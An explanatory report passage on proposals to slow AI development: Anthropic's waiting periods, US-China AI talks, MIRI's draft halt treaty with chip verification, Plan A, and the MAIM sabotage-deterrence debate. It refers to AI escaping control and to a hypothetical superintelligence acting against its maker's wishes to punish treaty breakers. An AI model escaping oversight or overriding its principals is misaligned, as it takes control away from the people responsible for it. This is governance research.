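The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. If each generation of models had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast AI research became. But companies could keep using their older models during the wait, and the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety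 nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, supports compulsory risk reports but expects companies to game them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic has one safety framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and a separate scaling policy of its own. He worries that a company can satisfy the legal version without taking it seriously. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the regulations, which would give them some reason to do more than the minimum.

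A bigger question is whether Anthropic will fight for such a law. Amodei says that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of his proposals, but says the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, an industry draft from October, did the opposite. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

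Smaller companies worry instead that rules written with the leading companies' help will protect those companies. Some AI legislation applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that this spares them the extra burden. Their objection is stronger against audits and risk reports, which cost a large company a smaller share of its income, than against a ceiling on capability. A ceiling hurts the leader most, because it has to wait there while its competitors catch up.

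### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by then. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which its researchers can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make the next one more capable.

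Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. But Amodei hopes to gain one or two extra years, and gaining even one would take almost nine such delays. If Anthropic now develops its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before. It hasn't stopped all work, since smaller research projects continue.

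Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after it had raised $81 billion by going public. This is weak evidence that caution costs a company little, because it covers one day of trading and the essay announcing the decision also contained good commercial news. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day after Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own.

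### Who else has slowed down

By December 2026, OpenAI had gone furthest in following Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that it had announced at least some form of embedded evaluators. He thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because evaluators might see valuable trade secrets. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, they say they intend to moderate the pace of this work without stopping it.

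The rest of the industry has done less. Google, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators but has no legal force. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Because a company can decide on such delays case by case, its competitors can't rely on them as they could on a common limit.

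Some critics think the approach is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one at a time could legitimize dangerous development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would support a pause that included every country, since the first reason would no longer apply. If not, Amodei's case depends on whether companies can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds little argument for that in the essay.

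Neither common limits nor an American law would bind Chinese developers, so the last step of Amodei's September plan is coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments. He acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, and he welcomes the new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline lets the two governments warn each other about escaped agents, but it gives neither a reason to train its next model more slowly.

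## Agreements between states to slow or halt development

A hotline is the mildest of four kinds of agreement between states. Two governments with a hotline promise to tell each other about certain accidents but can still build whatever they like. Shared safety standards would require developers to pass agreed tests before they use or release a model. A verified slowdown would limit development to an agreed pace and let each side check that the other is complying. A moratorium would halt a defined kind of development until stated conditions are met.

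| Agreement | What it forbids | What it costs the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Nothing | Some embarrassment, and clues about what their systems can do |
| Shared safety standards | Using or releasing models that fail agreed tests | Delays, and disclosure of testing methods |
| Verified slowdown | Progress faster than the agreed pace | Lost growth, inspectors in data centres, and the leader's chance to extend its lead |
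| Moratorium | Training any model above a set limit | The same costs, plus the benefits of better AI for as long as the halt lasts |

Only a slowdown or a moratorium reliably gives safety researchers more time. A hotline would instead help states handle accidents. If American AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing otherwise. A hotline could therefore keep such an accident from starting a war, but it wouldn't make the accident less likely.

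### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to let AI make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

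In September 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue held within the trade talks, Wallstreetcn reported. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They didn't quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

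The channel needs much work before anyone can use it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

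Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which they had been renting in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

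Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI take major military actions on its own. This goes further than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons but is vaguer, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "reasonable" regulation, but not regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

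United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. The outcome of that round is unconfirmed. In a Caixin opinion piece three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would be their first shared safety standard.

Several experts doubt that diplomacy will go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

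### A draft treaty for a halt

Some researchers have nevertheless written such a treaty, so that governments have a draft to negotiate from if they change their minds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI's governance team also produced Barnett and Scher's comparison of strategies.

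Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The authorities must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI trained its openly released gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

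Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its rated peak at low precision, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The rule therefore lets universities and small companies experiment freely, while a serious violation would take a long time.

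Developers can also improve AI without more chips, by finding better training methods. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powers later. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries can't succeed alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure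 for permitted uses, and deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to those that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means, potentially including attacks on data centres.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include several years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring.

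Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would

- delay AI's benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets,
- give up the American lead,
- expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors,
- create machinery that an authoritarian government could abuse.

They also concede that the political will doesn't exist, so they propose building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The new incident channel could count as one of these, although neither government has described it as a step toward a halt.

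### A plan for a slower arrival

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

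The plan has four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments slow AI progress so that safety research can catch up.
- **Research transparency.** Developers make their ideas public.
- **Wide diffusion.** AI spreads widely instead of remaining in the hands of a few.
- **Reversibility.** Governments avoid steps that they couldn't later undo.

Under Plan A, most AI progress comes from building more data centres, while governments try to hold back improvements in algorithms. Most proposals for a slowdown start by limiting compute instead. Plan A targets algorithms because governments can count data centres and decide how many to allow, whereas a new algorithm can appear without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years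 of ordinary progress.

One participant in the online discussion of Plan A reads it as a plan for a treaty that will eventually fail. The race would then resume, so a year of slowdown helps only if it advances alignment research more than AI capabilities. On this reading, the main protection against defection is that safety research would be further ahead when the deal broke down. Transparency should also reduce the gains from cheating. If every developer can read the best ideas, a country that breaks the agreement gets ahead mainly by using more chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. But transparency wouldn't expose a secret laboratory that read everyone else's work and published none of its own.

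### Why one design bans research and the other publishes it

The two designs differ on research partly because they allow for different amounts of time to solve alignment. If reliable alignment might take decades, a ten-year delay could end before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely, and research that brings superintelligence closer is dangerous. If ten years could be enough, researchers need increasingly capable models to study, and publishing the research lets outsiders check a company's safety claims.

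They also treat the spread of knowledge differently. A participant in the Plan A discussion argues that somebody will probably discover and publish a far more efficient algorithm, after which superintelligence could run on modest hardware and limits on data centres would not help. He wants criminal penalties for sharing advanced AI research without a security clearance, and Chinese officials permanently stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Both sides recognise that secrecy could also alarm other governments and lead them to spend more on their own research.

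Another participant pointed out that even if only the US and Chinese governments shared the secrets, each could secretly run a superintelligence once it knew of a very efficient algorithm. The deal would then survive only if each feared misalignment enough to hold back even while suspecting that the other hadn't. Publishing the algorithm would spread the danger further.

The main factual disagreement is still over how likely such a discovery is. A defender of Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, small laboratories are unlikely to make the breakthrough, and limits on data centres also slow research. If a few clever people could make the breakthrough with pencil and paper, only something like MIRI's research ban would help, and even that might fail.

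The AI Futures Project's publication includes a more drastic alternative to Plan A called Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. One author says Plan S might be better than Plan A.

### How verification would work

Scher and colleagues build their verification system on the scarcity of advanced chips, which few companies can make.

1. Governments find the chips that companies have already sold, using sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
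2. They track each new chip from the factory, so that nobody can divert it.
3. They bring any group of chips above the 16-chip limit into monitored facilities.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.
5. Where the agreement allows medium-sized training runs, inspectors check that developers use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.
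6. Governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to find out whether anyone is doing that research in secret.

At first, the fourth step requires inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later replace some inspections and reduce the exposure of secrets.

Finding old chips is necessary even though factories will soon make many more, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. A country that owned a million H100s and declared 99 per cent of them would still have 10,000 hidden. At the speed assumed above, those could perform 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the draft's upper limit, in about four months.

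A data centre with 10,000 H100s would draw roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is enough to leave traces in electricity records, but an electric steel furnace can draw several times as much, so a determined government might disguise the site as a factory. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts and would be far harder to hide.

A cheater could also divide 10,000 chips among 625 sites of 16 chips each, small enough to escape monitoring. Training would be slower because the chips would have to exchange data over ordinary networks, but the sites would cost only about $310 million at 2025 prices. The main obstacle would be diverting so many chips from a supply chain that inspectors are watching.

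Algorithms are much harder to inspect than chips because researchers can carry them in their heads or on a memory stick. Interviews and whistleblowers may reveal a large secret programme, but a small group could escape notice for years.

### How better algorithms undermine compute limits

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models over time. To keep capability at the same level, governments would have to cut both the training limits and the 16-chip limit by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would fall below one chip in less than three years.

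Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model with today's methods would take 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long an unmonitored group of 16 H100s would need to train such a model as algorithms improve. The last column assumes that a research ban slows this improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year.

| Years after the agreement | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year |
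|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 800 years |
| 7 | 11 months | 550 years |
| 10 | 12 days | 320 years |

Without restrictions on research, compute limits would lose most of their value within a decade, even if nobody cheated. The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year comes from a period when companies were spending heavily on research and experimenting with ever more chips, so progress would probably be slower under a compute limit, even without a research ban. But the estimate also averages over sudden jumps like the transformer, and another could come at any time.

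These figures also suggest a reason not to wait. If a halt begins before developers know how to train dangerous AI, governments have to control only training. Once a dangerous model exists, they must also control every computer that can run a copy of it. Scher and colleagues add that delay gives companies time to spread more chips around the world and states time to build secret facilities.

### Cheating

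Verification needs to catch serious violations before they succeed, but it doesn't need to catch every violation. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden project in any three-month period. They would find it 83 per cent of the time if it needed two years to build superintelligence, but only 36 per cent of the time if it needed six months. The time a cheater needs is therefore as important as the quality of inspection.

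Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their design is weak against a government that openly abandoned the agreement, because it leaves the chips in place and the government could use them at once. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the world would also lose the use of existing AI, which they judged too great a loss. If governments kept building data centres under Plan A, a violator would have even more chips.

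### What happens when the agreement ends

Critics of a pause warn that development would surge when it ended, because chips would keep accumulating while nobody could use them for training. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would have 32 times as much compute at the end. If algorithms also tripled in efficiency every year, the same amount of compute would be 243 times as effective, and the combined increase would be nearly 8,000-fold. Banning research on algorithms would therefore make the surge much smaller, as well as protecting the compute limits.

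The surge would be dangerous because developers could skip the intermediate models that safety researchers need to study, even though AI would end up no further ahead than it would have been without the halt. Governments could prevent the surge by raising the limits gradually, but only if the agreement ended by consent. If it collapsed in a crisis, each side would have a strong incentive to use all its chips immediately.

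A slowdown accumulates less unused capacity than a halt because developers keep using some of their new chips. But Plan A has a similar problem because governments would hold back algorithms while chips remained plentiful. If somebody then found an easy improvement that researchers had not explored, it would take effect across a huge stock of chips. A participant in the discussion suggests severely restricting the supply of chips instead and letting research continue more slowly, which they think might gain 15 to 30 years. This would leave less hardware for a surge, but nobody could take back the better algorithms.

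### Who controls the inspectors

Tracking chips, monitoring training and questioning researchers under an agreement would give the governments in charge considerable power. In the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would be in charge at first, and they would decide for everyone else what AI research is legal. Scher and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because if nothing changes, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of it.

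This comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon and obey its owners. If it is decades away, the world would accept the inspectors' power long before it faced the greater danger. If it would escape control, nobody could use it to rule, and the case for the agreement would rest on preventing extinction instead. The agreement's length also matters, because a council that governs for five years has less opportunity to entrench itself than one that governs for 40.

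### The price of delay

The benefits lost also depend on how long the halt lasts. About 60 million people die each year. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 200 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 2.4 percentage points. A 40-year delay would have to reduce it by almost ten points.

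Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies the agreement. By this calculation, a 10 per cent risk would easily justify a ten-year halt that removed most of it, but would barely justify a 40-year halt, even one that removed all of it. The case for a halt lasting decades is stronger for people who put the risk much higher, as many at MIRI do, or who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Governments could end the halt early if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. Existing models would remain available, so people would keep the medical advances that those models already make possible.

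### Why either side would sign

American officials see little reason to trade away their lead. Frudd reports that Bessent said on 20 November that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep its own laboratories at the frontier. He kept the promise about military decisions separate from the race, and such promises are easy to make because they don't affect who builds the best model.

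The state leading the race has reason to sign if it believes that racing is likely enough to end in a catastrophe that would destroy it too. Scher and colleagues think political will would follow if heads of government understood the danger. Their treaty therefore depends more on persuasion than on drafting, and current US policy suggests that Washington has not yet been persuaded.

A freeze can look like a trap to Beijing because it would preserve the American lead. The chip restrictions of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, can only strengthen that suspicion. A seat on the Executive Council would give China an equal say over the rules, but it wouldn't close the gap between Chinese and American models.

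The American and Chinese objections are hard to reconcile if they concern the same agreement. If a freeze would lock in an American advantage, Washington should find it attractive. Both governments can reject it only if each expects to do better by continuing. For instance, the United States may think its lead will grow while China thinks it will catch up, in which case at least one of them must be wrong. If Washington relaxed its chip controls to get China to sign, it could require China to use the chips in monitored data centres. The United States would then know where those chips were and what China was using them for, which it can't know about smuggled chips.

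## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that can't persuade its rival to sign an agreement could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert interference and escalating to open attacks if necessary. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to dominate.

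The threatened state has a reason to act whether or not its rival can control the AI. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, and one that stayed under control would let its owner dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises wouldn't help. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

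### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that states can already spy on each other's AI projects and cripple them, and will do so if they feel threatened enough. The recommendation is that states make this situation more stable by telling each other what they won't tolerate, allowing inspections, and not protecting their data centres so heavily that only a major attack could disable them. Making sabotage predictable is safer if states are going to sabotage each other anyway, but if they aren't, encouraging them to do it adds a new cause of war.

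Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the state making the threat, and gives a personal estimate for each.

| Step | Chance, if the steps before it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

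Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent. One reader of the essay estimated 60 per cent for a mild version of MAIM that relies mainly on cyberattacks. Another doubted that elderly party leaders would ever be sure enough of the danger to risk a war over it. These are guesses, but they show that people disagree as much about what governments will believe as about what they could do.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why, if the prediction is right, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. A defender of MAIM could answer that no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack.

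### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to do | Devastate its attacker in return | Disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds |
| What it has to observe | Missiles on their way | How close a rival's research is to superintelligence |
| What has to survive a first strike | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing, because the threat is to strike first rather than to retaliate |

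The RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War powers avoided direct war because neither could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that succeed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors drew the comparison with nuclear deterrence themselves, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it was only a teaching aid. They say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because the attacker acts before the danger arrives. In their view, the victim doesn't need to know who the attacker was, since the prospect of sabotage discourages states no matter who would carry it out. They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, because it has to prevent a dash for superintelligence only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement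 they can verify.

The threat works only if states can see a rival's progress, both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack, sabotage does lasting damage, and the victim does not respond with a war.

### Seeing the danger in time

A government can count its rival's chips and data centres from outside, but these don't show how good the rival's algorithms are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

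Spies can also raise false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews its rival's progress every three months and each time has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an attack is urgent. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their strategy includes inspections to improve visibility. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand these inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

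Until inspections begin, states would have to rely on espionage to measure a rival's progress, and a spy who can do that can often steal the rival's work too. A reader of one critique of MAIM suggested that theft is a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap that makes the leader threatening. That may be true for the leader's main rival, but theft also gives more people access to a dangerous model.

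### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. But companies approach this point gradually. AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, as METR found, though people still run it. A company could continue gradually without taking any single step that seemed to justify a war.

MIRI also thinks this red line comes too late, because autonomous research might very soon lead to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. It would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But a state would then have to threaten facilities that mostly do harmless commercial work, and its rival might not believe the threat.

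On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can more easily refrain from attacking power grids than from improving AI, which is the daily business of some of its largest companies.

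If words are not enough, Hendrycks and Khoja expect small early attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the victim needn't know who attacked. A company whose training run fails for unknown reasons may blame its own software and start again. Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim knows who did it and why, but that knowledge also lets the victim retaliate against the attacker.

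### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are hard to put underground, most companies have weak security, and few suppliers can make the best chips. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company would rather spend on getting ahead.

MIRI expects sabotage to cause delays rather than failure, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged and slowed each other's projects but never stopped them. War games reflect their designers' assumptions, so these results are weak evidence.

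Past attacks on weapons programmes have had mixed results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria didn't rebuild it.

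A trained AI model is harder to destroy than Iran's centrifuges because it is a file that its owner can copy to another site, whereas Iran had to replace each broken machine. Sabotage is therefore most likely to work before a dangerous model exists, when the attacker can target the chips and electricity needed to train it.

Even this chance shrinks as algorithms improve. A reader of Delaney's essay calculated that if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size much more easily. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

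A threat that only denies success may not deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues pointed out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival sabotage it. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and loses 5 by trying for it. If sabotage only makes the project fail, the state will try as long as it has more than a 5 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. If failure also brings a punishment worth 50, the state needs a chance of at least 37 per cent. Punishment makes the threat much stronger, but MIRI warns that it would probably mean attacking more than AI projects, which makes a wider war more likely.

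Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues despite it. That state has to spend money on protection and has a reason to choose less provocative methods. If it refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, it also reveals its intentions.

### Whether the victim would hold back

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. An open attack would be even riskier because, as Delaney notes, American commanders might be unable to tell whether an incoming long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington knew this, it would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

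In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to chicken, the game in which each driver wants the other to swerve. He cites the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely. If MAIM works like this, it depends on leaders frightening each other without causing the accident.

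A player can also try to win at chicken by giving up their own ability to swerve. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of this kind in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage while protecting and hiding its AI projects. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Limited cyberattacks are the form of sabotage least likely to escalate, because the victim can respond in kind. But if companies protected themselves well against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want American companies to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would also make the companies' models easier to steal.

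### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse, hide and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience rather than trying to win the race or limit its pace. The two proposals aren't independent, because both come from RAND and Mueller was one of Mazarr's co-authors on the earlier critique of MAIM.

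Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, neither country will face a moment when it must attack or accept defeat, and well-protected data centres will make both sides calmer. If a sudden intelligence explosion is possible, the same protection looks much more dangerous, because neither side could see or stop the other's attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily protected race would lead to panic. The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres largely because they disagree about how quickly superintelligence would arrive.

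### A threat in support of an agreement

An agreement could help with two of MAIM's weaknesses. Governments would choose the red line together, and inspectors would watch for violations, so governments would not have to guess from stolen documents whether a rival had crossed the line. The threat of sabotage would in turn give governments a way to stop a violation, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without one. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues keeps such a threat as a last resort.

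The threat of sabotage might make an agreement easier to reach by reducing what a country gains from accelerating alone. In the earlier example from RAND's model of the decision to accelerate, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of building AGI first from 50 to 90 per cent, a gain worth 20 to it. If likely sabotage reduced that 90 per cent to 60, the gain would be worth only 5. An expected shared loss of more than 5, instead of more than 20, would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. This assumes that both sides believe the sabotage would work.

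A state that threatens sabotage also has to restrain its own AI development. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. China would have a better chance of getting the United States to slow down if it offered to slow down too.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* provides for destroying new compute if the deal fails. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so without this provision a country would have far more chips to race with when the deal collapsed than when it began. Destroying the new chips would remove most of that advantage, and each side would know this before deciding whether to cheat. But any better algorithms would survive, and the provision would fail if a violator could protect its new data centres.

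Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public commitment to punish defectors by more than they gained. Such a harsh rule makes sense when cheating is hard to detect. If a cheater loses its gains only when caught, and inspectors catch only one cheater in four, the punishment on top of that loss has to be more than three times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. Manheim suggests that a future superintelligence could carry out the punishment, using the commitment as a guide to how to treat the people who broke an agreement to build it. This would deter only someone who expected the AI to respect other people's agreements more than its maker's wishes.

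## Broad coalitions and public pressure

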